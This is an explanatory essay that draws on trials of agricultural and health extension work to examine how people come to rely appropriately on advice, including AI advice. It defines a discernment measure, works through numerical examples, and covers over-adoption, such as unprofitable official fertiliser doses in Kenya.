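# What the evidence on extension workers implies for AI literacy and calibrated reliance

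## Extension workers, AI advice and calibrated reliance

An extension worker is a trained person who brings technical advice on agriculture or health to people outside the institution that produced it. When a research station works out how far apart to plant maize, or a health ministry chooses a treatment for childhood diarrhoea, the worker takes that advice to a village, explains it in the local language and answers questions about it. The farmers, patients and households who receive the advice are the worker's clients. They can rarely check it for themselves before they act, and some of it will be wrong for their soil or their child.

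People who take advice from an AI system are in much the same position as people who take advice from an extension worker. AI tools now answer questions about crop pests and illness from both extension workers and their clients, and some of the answers are wrong. Researchers have studied extension in the field for far longer than they have studied AI advice, so the evidence on extension workers is a natural place to look for what gets people to follow good advice and reject bad advice.

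### Who extension workers are

Davis, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Agricultural Extension Services*, date agricultural extension as a formal institution to the 1850s. In the 1970s many poorer countries had only a state service. Charities, private companies and farmers' organisations moved in from the 1980s, after market liberalisation and much disappointment with the government model. How far to trust the advice depends partly on who employs the adviser. A pesticide firm that sends out advisers wants to sell more pesticide, while a company that buys the harvest benefits from a good crop. In India, government agents reach about 10% of farm households, and dealers in seed and chemicals fill part of the gap. Pethe (2026) points out in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* that these dealers' sales depend directly on what they recommend.

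Most countries have one agricultural agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* Pethe gives about 1,150 farmers per agent in India and about 5,000 in Kenya, which leaves agents little time for courses on AI or anything else. Ethiopia has far more agents, with 43 per 10,000 farmers, or one for roughly 230, according to *Digital farmer registry and tailored extension and advisory services in Ethiopia* (2023), a note from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). Twenty-five colleges train them, and each kebele, the smallest unit of local government, has an average of three agents with different specialisms.

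The counterpart in health is the community health worker, who has limited clinical training and serves a local community. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, and UNICEF counted 1,005,007 of them in Africa in 2025, or one for every 1,235 people, according to ReliefWeb's *Africa Makes Encouraging Progress Towards Community Health Worker Deployment*. India has 971,000 village health activists in a single cadre, according to the opening paper of the series *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era*. Pay in Africa ranges from $10 to $300 a month, with a median of $50, and many workers receive no salary. Of the nearly 194,000 workers whom the charity World Vision (2025) supports, 133,609 are volunteers attached to a health ministry and 30,122 are on a ministry's payroll.

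Training varies even more than pay. It lasts from a few days to the three years that Nigeria's community health extension workers spend on their diploma, according to the training paper in *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era*. *Understanding the factors affecting attrition and intention to leave* reports that in rural Ethiopia two health extension workers look after about 5,000 people, and that they are normally secondary-school graduates from the area with a year's training. They are salaried government employees, and *Trained health extension workers correctly identify high blood pressure* lists village residence and the local language among the conditions for the job. For Bangladesh, *Community health workers and Covid-19* lists government family welfare assistants with one month of training, family welfare visitors with eighteen months, and village women who volunteer for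 the charity BRAC. A volunteer with three days of training may have almost no basis for doubting wrong advice from an AI, whereas a worker with three years of clinical training has some.

### How advice travels, and where AI enters

In the textbook model, advice passes from researchers to an extension service, then to its field staff, and then to farmers. The World Bank's "training and visit" system, which many countries ran in the 1980s and 1990s, scheduled regular classes for staff and regular visits to farms. One agent cannot visit a thousand farms, so agents have usually worked through a few chosen farmers.

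Malawi has used lead farmers nationwide since 2009. A lead farmer is someone the village elects to help deliver up to three farming practices, unpaid, after being trained in them. Ragasa (2019), in *Modeling the Effectiveness of the Lead Farmer Approach*, found at least one trained lead farmer in 88% of the communities in a national survey, but only 13% of households had received farming advice from one in the previous two years. Each step at which a person hears advice and passes it on is a relay. Advice that goes from a researcher to an agent to a lead farmer to a neighbour passes through two relays, and content can be lost at each.

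An AI system can advise the extension worker, who then decides what to tell the client, or it can answer the client directly on her own phone. The same product often does both. MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot from the Indian state of Maharashtra, takes spoken or typed questions in local dialects, searches material from research institutes and the agriculture department, and returns a short answer with its source. Users downloaded it more than 3 million times in a few months, and the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) lists both farmers and frontline staff as users. The article presents the visible source as the farmer's reason to trust the answer. Knowing where the advice came from does help, but she still has to judge whether it suits her field. A similar chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green has reached 460,000 farmers and extension workers in five countries. Much of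 the interest in these tools comes from their lower cost. The World Bank puts conventional extension at about $5 per farmer a year and gives two figures for AI-assisted services, under $1 and $1.50.

When a worker passes on advice from an AI, the worker decides whether to rely on the AI, and the client decides whether to rely on the worker. Either decision can be wrong even if the other is right. A health worker may accept a wrong dose from a chatbot, and a mother who finds the dose odd may refuse it. Or the worker may catch the mistake and give the correct dose, but a mother who distrusts government staff may ignore her. The client may also have good reason to trust the worker after years of good advice, but no way of knowing that this week's advice came from a new app.

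### Four cases and a formula

AI literacy means knowing what AI systems can and cannot do, and how to judge and use their output. Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. A worker can know about AI's limits without acting on that knowledge. For example, a worker may pass a quiz on chatbot errors and still copy down a wrong dose at the end of a long day.

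Advice is right or wrong, and the person follows it or does not, which gives four cases.

| | Person follows the advice | Person sets it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Calibrated | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Calibrated |

AI researchers usually call the calibrated cells "appropriate reliance". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. They list automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny, among the causes of over-reliance. They list the opposite habit, treating a machine's advice as inferior from the start, among the causes of under-reliance. The definition also applies to large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and give advice in ordinary language. For appropriate reliance on these models, *Measuring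 and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) requires both using the helpful output and refusing the unhelpful output. This is harder to apply in practice because one chatbot answer may name the right pest but the wrong dose, and a researcher then has to score the two claims separately.

Discernment puts the four cases into one number. It is the share of right advice that a person follows minus the share of wrong advice that she follows:

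D = (right advice followed ÷ all right advice) − (wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice)

A perfectly calibrated person scores 1. Someone who is as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice scores 0, and someone who is more likely to follow wrong advice scores below 0.

Suppose an AI system gives three users the same 100 pieces of advice, 80 of which are right. The first user follows all of them, the second tosses a coin to decide whether to follow each one, and the third is selective, following 72 of the right pieces and 4 of the wrong ones.

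| User | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Share of all advice followed | Discernment | Errors of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 20 |
| Tosses a coin | 40 | 10 | 50% | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 50 |
| Selective | 72 | 4 | 76% | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 12 |

Now suppose that a trainer tells the user who follows everything to be careful because AI makes mistakes, but doesn't tell her where the mistakes lie. If she can't spot them herself, she can only follow less of the advice, and she ends up like the coin-tosser. She acts on 10 wrong pieces instead of 20, which looks like success to anyone who counts only over-reliance, but she also rejects 40 right ones, and her discernment is still 0. The same warning harms the selective user if she responds by dropping, at random, half of what she would have followed. She is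 left with 36 right pieces and 2 wrong ones, and her discernment falls from 0.7 to 0.35.

Real people probably drop the advice they find least convincing first, a case covered by signal detection theory. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to separate a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong, written d′, from a general readiness to accept advice. The ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right advice followed, F is the share of wrong advice followed, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The selective user has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1. If she keeps the same ability but becomes so strict that she follows only 2% of wrong advice, she will follow about 53% of right advice, and her discernment will drop to 0.51. If she is instead so lenient that she follows half of all wrong advice, she will follow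 about 98% of right advice, with a discernment of 0.48, and some caution would help her. A general warning can therefore improve the discernment of someone who has good doubts and overrides them, but it does not change d′ or help a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong.

This is also why a test of AI users should include correct AI answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that a test rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors people catch. The paper treats over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict.

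An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite shift, towards more acceptance. In it, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. The fuller display raised the share of right advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, and the share of wrong advice they followed from 56.2% to 64.6%. Discernment barely changed, from about 0.12 to about 0.13, but correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because most of the advice was right and people followed more of it. Both groups would have done better, at 75%, by accepting every verdict.

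How readily a person should accept advice depends on how often it is right and how much harm each kind of error does, which a discernment score alone does not show. In the example of 100 pieces of advice, following everything and following nothing both have a discernment of 0, but the first leads to 20 errors and the second to 80. Following everything is therefore better if both kinds of error are equally harmful. If following a wrong piece does five times as much harm as missing a right one, as it might with a drug dose, following nothing is better, with 80 units of harm against 100. The selective user does better than both in each case, with 12 units of harm when the errors are equally harmful and 28 when they are not.

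The formula also applies when advice passes through a chain of people. Suppose the selective user is an extension worker who passes on only the AI advice she accepts, and her clients follow half of what she tells them, whatever its quality. They act on 36 of the 80 right pieces of advice and 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so the chain's discernment is 0.35. It would double if they followed everything she told them. If she passed on all the AI advice, the chain's discernment would be 0 however much her clients trusted her.

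The measure wrongly credits people for agreeing with advice they never needed. A farmer who was going to plant in rows anyway "follows" the advice to plant in rows. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from cases in which the person and the AI already agree. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded a first decision, then showed the AI's advice, then recorded a final decision. Results measured this way look quite different. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to fake hotel reviews, and looked at the cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first judgement. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The difference between these rates gives a discernment score of 0.14, and most of the shortfall from a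 perfect score of 1 came from people rejecting right answers.

### Why adoption does not measure calibrated reliance

Studies of agricultural extension have mostly measured whether farmers adopted what the extension service recommended. Ragasa, for example, measured whether Malawian farmers had heard of practices such as mulching and pit planting, and whether they used them. Adoption is a reasonable measure of a service whose advice is known to be good, but it does not show whether clients can tell good advice from bad, because the adoption rate counts both kinds of advice that people followed. The selective user in the example adopts 76% of the advice she hears, and a person who follows 76% of all advice at random has the same adoption rate but a discernment of 0.

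The advice is also less reliable than it may seem. Extension services have tended to recommend whatever raises yields on test plots, as Davis and colleagues note, but farmers also have to consider what the inputs cost and what happens in a bad year. Davis and colleagues cite a review of 41 rigorously evaluated programmes, of which only 12 significantly improved yields or profits. In some of the others, the farmers who ignored the advice may have judged it correctly.

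Failure to adopt is also ambiguous because some farmers believe the advice but cannot afford to follow it. Pethe describes a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize, learns from an AI app that it has fall armyworm, and cannot afford the spray the app recommends. She believes the advice, but in a survey she would look the same as a neighbour who thought the app was wrong. Teaching her about AI would not change what she does.

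Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether reliance was appropriate either. A person can trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, or rely on one she distrusts because she has no alternative. Raees and Papangelis reach the same conclusion about two popular behavioural measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer. Like the adoption rate, neither measure takes account of whether the AI was right.

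### What different kinds of study can establish

In a randomized trial, researchers decide by lottery who receives a programme. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a later difference between them is an effect of the programme. The untreated group also shows how many farmers would have planted in rows without advice.

Advice spreads beyond the people assigned to receive it, however, because neighbours talk and an extension worker who has learned something new will use it with all of her clients. Researchers therefore often run cluster-randomized trials, which randomly assign whole villages, clinics or workers. This makes the estimates less precise, because people in one village resemble each other. With 50 villages of 20 households each, and a tenth of the variation in the outcome lying between villages, 1,000 households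 provide about as much information as 345 independent ones.

Quasi-experimental studies do not use a lottery to decide who receives a programme. Researchers compare people who received it with similar people who did not, or follow both groups over time, and then have to argue that nothing else explains the difference. Selection can bias the comparison, because farmers who seek out advice may be keener or richer to begin with. Ragasa used survey rounds from 2016 and 2018 and a statistical model that accounts for fixed differences between households, and found no effect of contact with lead farmers on adoption of the main practices. The model cannot account for unmeasured household differences that changed between the rounds.

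Researchers can sometimes see how far a matched comparison would have misled them. Davis and colleagues describe a service in India and Kenya that sent farmers personalised advice based on photographs of their crops. Comparing users with similar non-users would have suggested that the advice worked, but the randomized comparison showed that it changed knowledge and practices no more than generic advice did. Where nobody can be kept out of a programme, researchers can still randomly choose whom to encourage to use it. In Zambia, researchers sent randomly chosen people text reminders to watch a farming show on national television. This design measures the effect on people who watched because of the reminder, and they may not resemble the rest of the audience.

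Researchers can measure discernment with these designs only if they also know, case by case, whether the advice was right. In the used-car experiment, three automotive experts judged this without seeing the AI's verdicts. In the field, researchers need a soil test, a laboratory result or a profit calculation for each kind of plot. They then compare the programme's effect where the advice holds with its effect where it does not. Suppose that, without a training course, 40% of farmers use a fertiliser both on plots where it is profitable and on plots where it is not. With the course, 60% use it where it is profitable and 55% where it is not. Adoption has risen by 20 percentage points on the first kind of plot and 15 on the second, so discernment, the gap between the two rates, has risen from 0 to 0.05.

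## What a human messenger adds to advice

A farmer may act on a neighbour's advice after ignoring the same advice in a text message. This helps her if the neighbour's involvement makes the advice more likely to be right for her, for instance because he has tried the practice on similar soil and would have dropped it if it had failed. If she acts only because a familiar person is reassuring, she will also follow more wrong advice. Researchers have tested the messenger's effect by changing who delivers the advice or what people are told about who produced it. They mostly report how often people followed the advice overall, so readers need other evidence to judge how good the advice was and why people followed it.

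### Neighbours as messengers in Malawi

BenYishay and Mobarak (2014), in *Social Learning and Communication*, compared three kinds of messenger in rural Malawi. More than half of extension posts there were vacant, and each worker in the sample was responsible for about 2,450 households. The researchers randomly chose 120 of 168 villages to receive advice on a new farming practice and left the other 48 as a comparison group.

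The researchers matched each practice to the local climate before involving any messengers. In four dry districts, the advice was to try pit planting, sowing maize in shallow pits that hold moisture instead of on the usual ridges. In four wetter districts, it was to try Chinese composting, a way of turning crop residues into compost after the harvest. Few farmers knew either practice. In the comparison villages, 12% had heard of pit planting and 2% knew roughly how big the pits should be. Of those who had not tried it, 85% gave lack of information as the main reason.

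*Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary by the randomized-trial research network J-PAL, describes a trial in 120 villages. In 25 of them, the extension worker taught the practice without help from farmers. In 50, the worker trained a lead farmer, who was supposed to be literate, quick to adopt new methods and respected as a leader. In the other 45, the worker trained five peer farmers, ordinary villagers whom local social groups had nominated. Every village chose both its lead farmer and its peer farmers before a lottery assigned villages to the three groups, so the researchers could compare the trained farmers with untrained farmers chosen in the same way in other villages.

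Half of the messengers of each type could also earn a reward. In the first year, they earned it if a sample of villagers raised their average score on a test about the practice by 20 percentage points. In the second year, they earned it if the share of farmers using the practice rose by 20 percentage points. Extension workers could earn a bicycle, lead farmers a large bag of fertiliser, and peer farmers a package of legume seed each. The rewards were worth about $80 per village for every type of messenger.

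Peer farmers who were offered no reward learned so little that their test scores were hard to distinguish from those of untrained peer farmers elsewhere. Those offered a reward scored about twice as high as the untrained ones and as high as the lead farmers. They also worked harder at teaching. J-PAL reports that 81.2% of rewarded peer farmers held at least one demonstration or training session, against 39.1% of unrewarded ones. The reward made both lead and peer farmers more likely to use the practice on their own land, especially peer farmers.

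Other villagers learned more as a result. Where peer farmers could earn a reward, villagers scored 12 percentage points higher on the test than in the comparison villages, where the average score was 9%. Where peer farmers could not earn one, the gain was 3 points and not statistically significant. The pattern was reversed for extension workers. Villagers gained 18 to 20 points when the workers had no reward to earn and 6 points when they did. BenYishay and Mobarak call this surprising, and the reversal mostly disappeared when they looked at adoption a year later.

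J-PAL's summary lists a later version of the study, BenYishay and Mobarak's *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication* (2019), and most of its adoption estimates are larger than those in the 2014 paper. The table shows how many percentage points higher adoption was in villages where the messenger could earn a reward than in the comparison villages.

| Messenger | Pit planting, 2014 paper | Pit planting, J-PAL | Composting, 2014 paper | Composting, J-PAL |
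|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension worker | 5.5 | no increase | 19.0 | 12.6 |
| Lead farmer | 6.3 | 7 | 14.4 | 27.5 |
| Five peer farmers | 10.2 | 14 | 26.1 | 39.1 |

Rewarded peer farmers ranked first for both practices in both sources, though the sources differ on who ranked second for composting. The pit-planting figures are self-reported, but inflated answers are unlikely to explain them, because trained observers who checked farms in 34 villages found an even larger increase of 13.6 points with rewarded peer farmers.

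The 2014 paper found that, without the reward, extension workers raised the use of pit planting by about 2 points and lead and peer farmers had almost no effect. Giving a local person the job of passing on advice was therefore not enough to spread the practice. Malawi's lead farmers normally work unpaid, which may help explain why so few households in Ragasa's national survey had received advice from one.

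A later trial in Malawi, described in J-PAL's *Targeting Central Lead Farmers to Boost Agricultural Technology Adoption in Malawi*, tested whether well-connected lead farmers would do better. Training made the lead farmers 25.8 percentage points more likely to adopt pit planting than comparable farmers, according to the Agricultural Technology Adoption Initiative (ATAI). Adoption among their neighbours stayed fairly low, and any increase came largely from households with links to both of the trained lead farmers in the village.

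### Why farmers listened to ordinary neighbours

The peer farmers' advantage was that their farms were more like everyone else's. About 43% of villagers said the average peer farmer's land was similar in size to their own, against 34% for the lead farmer. Trust alone does not explain the peer farmers' success, because villagers in BenYishay and Mobarak's comparison group rated lead farmers as more trustworthy and better at farming. Villagers also talked to the average lead farmer more regularly.

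The paper explains why this should matter with a small model. A farmer wants to know the best way to use a practice on her own land, written k\*. What she hears from a messenger is

s = k\* + |x − θ| ÷ ρ

where |x − θ| is the difference between his farm and hers, and ρ is the precision of his message, which costs him effort. The second term is the error in what she hears. It grows as the farms become less alike and shrinks as he puts in more effort. If her uncertainty before the conversation has variance σ², her uncertainty afterwards has variance

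1 ÷ (1/σ² + ρ²/(x − θ)²)

When σ², ρ and the difference between the farms are all 1, the conversation reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5. If the farms are half as different, the variance falls to 0.2. Doubling the precision, ρ, instead has the same effect. The reward affects the variance through ρ, and the choice of an ordinary farmer affects it through the difference between the farms.

The data broadly fit this account. Rewarded peer farmers whose farms were closest in size to their neighbours' were 36 percentage points more successful at persuading them, while those who had talked to their neighbours most often before the study did worse. Neighbours also adopted more where the peer farmers had used the practice themselves, even after BenYishay and Mobarak controlled for the peer farmers' other teaching efforts. A farmer who walks past a neighbour's pits can see how he dug them and, a few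 months later, how the maize did. A result from a farm like hers is good evidence about her own, so following a neighbour because of such results should help her tell right advice from wrong.

BenYishay and Mobarak did not randomly assign farm sizes, so peer farmers with typical farms may have been persuasive for other reasons. The experiment also compared five peer farmers with one lead farmer, to keep costs equal. The difference between peer and lead farmers remained after the researchers controlled for the number of messengers per household, which makes it less likely that the number of messengers alone explains it.

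### Did the advice work?

In the pit-planting districts, villages whose peer farmers could earn a reward had maize yields 179 kilograms per hectare (10.7%) higher than villages whose peer farmers could not, after adjusting for starting yields. The reward led only about one farmer in ten to adopt pit planting. If the whole gain came from those farmers, their yields must have more than doubled, whereas earlier studies had found gains of 50 to 100%. BenYishay and Mobarak note that their estimate is too imprecise to rule out the earlier range. Pit planting probably raised yields, but by how much is uncertain. Labour hours fell and herbicide use rose.

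For composting, the estimated yield gain was 66 kilograms per hectare, and smaller after adjusting for earlier yields. Neither estimate was statistically significant. The rewarded peer farmers therefore increased adoption more for the practice with weaker evidence of a benefit. The two practices were taught in different districts, and more farmers already knew some form of composting, so this does not show that farmers preferred the worse practice.

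The reward depended on how many farmers used the practice, not on whether their harvests improved, so a peer farmer would have earned the same bag of seed for spreading a practice that failed. Villagers rated rewarded peer farmers as more honest and more knowledgeable than unrewarded ones, so the reward did not make them more sceptical, although it is unclear how many of them knew about it.

Sellers of farm supplies often have a similar incentive, even though no ministry chooses what they promote. In Gujarat, India, researchers visited 36 local dealers, who advised farmers in person and earned commission on their sales, and recorded what they recommended. Cole and Fernando (2020), in *‘Mobile’ising Agricultural Advice*, report that the dealers rarely tailored their advice to the farmer's pest problem and often recommended pesticides that no longer worked against the main cotton pests.

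### Advice by phone and text message

In their own trial, Cole and Fernando offered cotton farmers in Gujarat another source of advice, a free telephone service called Avaaj Otalo. It sent weekly recorded messages about weather, pests and crops. Farmers could also call to record a question, and agronomists recorded an answer. The two-year trial covered 1,200 households in 40 villages. A third received the service alone, a third received nothing, and a third received the service and an invitation to one session a year with extension staff, lasting about two and a half hours. The researchers added the sessions because they worried that farmers would not trust a purely digital service.

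That worry was mostly unfounded. Trust in advice by mobile phone was 0.6 on a 10-point scale in the control group at the start, and the service raised trust by about 5.9 points. Nearly 90% of the farmers offered the service called it, and 40% asked a question. Those who also had the yearly session used the service for 7.3 hours over the two years, compared with 6.2 hours for those who did not, but the two groups hardly differed on most other outcomes.

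Farmers' reported trust rose a lot, but their behaviour changed little. An index of recommended cotton-growing practices rose by about 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect that Cole and Fernando treat with caution because they had tested many outcomes. Spending on seed, irrigation and other inputs rose by about 1,850 rupees, or 8% of its starting level, and the trial found no systematic gain in yields or profits. Harvests vary so much from year to year that the trial could easily have missed a modest gain.

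The trial does not show what happens when advice involves no person at all, because farmers heard answers in the recorded voices of agronomists who worked for a local charity and could listen to other farmers' questions. Text messages have less of this human element. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments that tested them on a much larger scale, with more than 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. All six programmes gave advice on agricultural lime, which reduces soil acidity, and four also recommended particular fertilisers.

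The texts multiplied farmers' odds of following the recommendations by 1.22. If 10% would have followed a recommendation without the texts, about 12% did so with them. The average increase across the programmes was also about 2 percentage points. The increase mostly disappeared after one season unless the texts continued. Messages with more detail about local soils did no better than simple ones.

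One of the experiments, with 5,890 customers of farm-supply shops in Kenya, directly tested whether contact with a person would add to the effect of text messages. Besides a control group, one group received only texts, another received texts and a call from a field officer, and a third received texts and the offer of a call. The calls had no detectable effect beyond that of the texts. In the three programmes run by One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that already trained the farmers in person, fewer than 1% of farmers used the hotline for questions about lime.

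Unlike the field officer on the phone, rewarded peer farmers in Malawi had plots in the village that other farmers could look at, and they came back week after week. This could explain why they appear to have achieved so much more than a call or a yearly session, though the trials differ too much for a direct comparison. Buying a bag of lime is a different decision from digging hundreds of pits. Fabregas and colleagues also counted purchases, whereas much of the Malawian data on pit planting came from farmers' own reports. This matters because surveys in the East African experiments showed larger effects on lime use than purchase records did.

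Texts are also so cheap that a service can be worth running even if it persuades few people, provided its advice is sound. Some services in Kenya charged less than $0.003 per message in 2020, while the Malawian programme with rewarded peer farmers cost about $17 per household, including data collection. Fabregas and colleagues estimate that a large text programme would return $46 for every dollar spent, although they took the yield gains from agronomic studies rather than measuring them on the farms. BenYishay and Mobarak estimate a return of $4.50 per dollar for pit planting, using yields they measured.

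The lime advice seems to have been sound for most of the farmers who received it. Fabregas and colleagues examined more than 9,000 soil tests from the study areas. Where the programmes recommended lime, 90% of the samples had a pH below 6.0, the lower end of the best range for crops, and 68% were below 5.5, the usual threshold for strongly acidic soil. For the rest, a mistake cost little, because the texts raised spending on lime by less than a dollar per farmer.

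In a trial reported in *Information delivery in times of crisis*, Goeb, Maredia and colleagues (2025) texted maize farmers in Myanmar guidance on fall armyworm, a caterpillar that destroys crops, after the military coup, when trust in outside information was low. Some farmers received only the texts, while others also had support from a lead farmer. Both groups learned more about the pest than the control group. There is suggestive evidence that farmers with a lead farmer spent more on pesticides and hired labour than the control group, and that their spraying limited the damage better than spraying by farmers who had only texts.

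If that result holds up, the lead farmers both persuaded people to spray and helped them spray well. Pesticide works only if the farmer applies it at the right time and in the right place, and that is easier to learn from someone standing in the field than from a text.

### A banker's name on an AI's advice

In each of these trials, human involvement changed several things at once, including the effort put into teaching and what farmers could see for themselves. An experiment at a large German savings bank came closer to isolating the effect of knowing that a person was involved. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained an AI on about a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. They showed its risk ratings to 27 bankers, who made the final decision on whether to recommend investing in each loan. The bankers' final recommendations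 matched the AI's 70% of the time. On average, the bankers' recommendations were no more accurate than the AI's, which were an estimated 3 percentage points more accurate, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers then recruited customers at two branches and gave each of them €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. Customers made their decisions once without advice and once with it, and a lottery paid some of them the real outcome of one decision. The analysis covers 130 customers in three randomly assigned groups. One group received the AI's advice and knew it came from an AI. Another received advice the bankers had produced with the AI, with a description that mentioned both. The third received this same advice, but the description mentioned only a banker. No banker spoke to the customers about the loans. The groups differed in the description they saw on the screen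 and, for some loans, in the advice itself.

Customers' final decisions agreed with the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker with AI than when it came from an AI alone. The AI and the bankers gave different recommendations on two of the ten loans and different risk ratings on six, which could have affected this result. But on the four loans where the advice was identical, agreement was still higher with the banker, at 79% against 68%. The effect was 21.3 points for loans the adviser rated high-risk and 9.4 points, which was not statistically significant, for the others.

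Customers followed the advice slightly more, by 5.4 points, when the description mentioned only a banker than when it mentioned a banker and an AI. This does not support one possible explanation, that customers expected the two together to give better advice than either alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 43 customers in each group, the experiment could not rule out a small penalty for mentioning the AI.

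Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in an online experiment with 87 people. Everyone received identical recommendations and learned that the advice was right about 70% of the time. After adjusting for other differences, people followed it about 7 percentage points more often when the adviser was a banker who had worked with AI. Higher expectations of the banker's accuracy did not explain this. Before learning who their adviser was, participants had guessed on average that a banker would be right less than 70% of the time and the AI close to 70%.

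Emotional trust, a feeling of comfort in relying on the adviser, did help explain the effect. People who were unsure of their own decisions reported more emotional trust when a banker was involved, and those who reported more trust tended to follow the advice more. More confident people showed no such pattern. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main effect because the researchers randomly assigned the adviser but not the feeling. They also asked about emotional trust only after people had made their final decisions, so some participants may have reported more trust because they had just followed the advice.

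Customers in the bank also earned more from their final decisions when the advice came from a banker with AI. The advice was right for seven of the ten loans, so customers who followed more of it usually made better decisions. Yang and colleagues estimated the increase at 45%, but they used the logarithm of each payoff, which gives great weight to cases where a customer lost nearly everything. The average gain in euros could be quite different.

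### The same reassurance with bad advice

If a banker's name makes people more comfortable without making them better judges, it should increase their use of wrong advice as much as right advice. Yang and colleagues warn of this risk. Suppose human involvement makes people 15 percentage points more likely to follow any piece of advice, which is close to the result at the bank. The table shows what would happen with 100 pieces of advice. It uses the same two levels of harm as the earlier example.

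| Right pieces out of 100 | Extra right pieces followed | Extra wrong pieces followed | Net benefit, equal harm | Net benefit, wrong advice five times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 13.5 | 1.5 | +12 | +6 |
| 70 | 10.5 | 4.5 | +6 | −12 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | −30 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 10.5 | −6 | −48 |

Discernment stays the same in every row because people follow 15 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong advice. If following a wrong piece of advice does c times as much harm as missing a right one, people benefit from the extra reliance only when more than c ÷ (1 + c) of the advice is right. That threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally harmful and about 83% when following wrong advice is five times as harmful. At that ratio, advice as accurate as the bank's would do damage, and a reassuring person would increase the damage.

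People in the savings-bank study relied on the banker most when they were unsure. This also suggests that a human messenger has the most influence on the people least likely to notice a mistake, such as a mother who doesn't know what dose her child needs when a health worker reads one out from a chatbot.

When an extension service gives its workers an AI tool, the effect depends on what the workers do with the answers. If clients of the selective worker in the earlier example follow 65% of what she tells them instead of 50%, the discernment of the whole chain rises from 0.35 to about 0.46. If the worker passes on everything, the same change means clients act on 52 right pieces of advice instead of 40, but also on 13 wrong ones instead of 10, and discernment does not improve.

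Clients cannot easily tell these two workers apart, since both are familiar people giving advice in person. The service can tell them apart by comparing the quality of the workers' final advice with that of the AI's original answers, as Yang and colleagues did with the bankers. If the bank had looked only at its customers, it would have seen them following more advice and earning more money, and might have concluded that the bankers improved the advice.

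## Over-adoption: following advice where it does not hold

Over-adoption means using a practice, product or tool more than is beneficial, or where it does not work. People may use too much of something useful, such as a second dose of fertiliser that costs more than the extra grain is worth. They may use it in the wrong conditions, as when a rice grower applies nitrogen before her seedlings can absorb it, or a health worker gives malaria drugs to a child whose fever has another cause. Or they may use something that doesn't work at all, such as the outdated pesticides that dealers recommended to cotton farmers in Gujarat.

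Over-adoption is different from a reasonable choice that turns out badly. Suppose fertiliser costs 100 shillings and produces extra maize worth 150 shillings in four seasons out of five, but only 40 shillings in a dry one. On average it brings in 128 shillings, so a farmer who loses money in the dry season has been unlucky and should use it again. If it brought in 150 shillings in only one season out of five and 40 in the rest, the average would be 62, and using it would be over-adoption even in the year when she made a profit.

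Whether a farmer has over-adopted depends on the practice's average return in her conditions, and one harvest is weak evidence of that. Over-adoption also need not be her fault. She may have good reason to trust her agriculture ministry, and if the ministry is wrong about her land, she will lose money by following its advice.

### When the official dose loses money

Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture recommended hybrid seed and fertiliser for maize because they had raised yields by 40 to 100% on experimental farms. *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2008) tested whether using them was profitable on ordinary farms in Busia, a fairly poor district in western Kenya. The trials ran for six growing seasons from July 2000, on the farms of randomly chosen parents of schoolchildren.

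On each farm, a field officer measured out three small adjacent plots. In the first trials, two of the plots were randomly assigned to treatments. One received fertiliser once the maize was knee-high, and the other received the ministry's full package of hybrid seed, planting fertiliser and the knee-high dose. The farmer cultivated the third plot as usual. Several trials also compared different doses of the knee-high fertiliser, including the official dose of a teaspoon per planting hole. A Dutch charity paid for the inputs, and its staff helped apply them and weighed the harvest.

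The return in the table is the value of the extra maize minus the cost of the inputs, divided by that cost.

| Treatment | Average increase in yield | Average return over the season | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon | 28% | 4.8% | −27.7% |
| ½ teaspoon | 48% | 36.0% | 23.9% |
| 1 teaspoon (official dose) | 63% | −10.8% | −16.9% |
| Ministry's full package | 91% | −38.9% | −49.4% |

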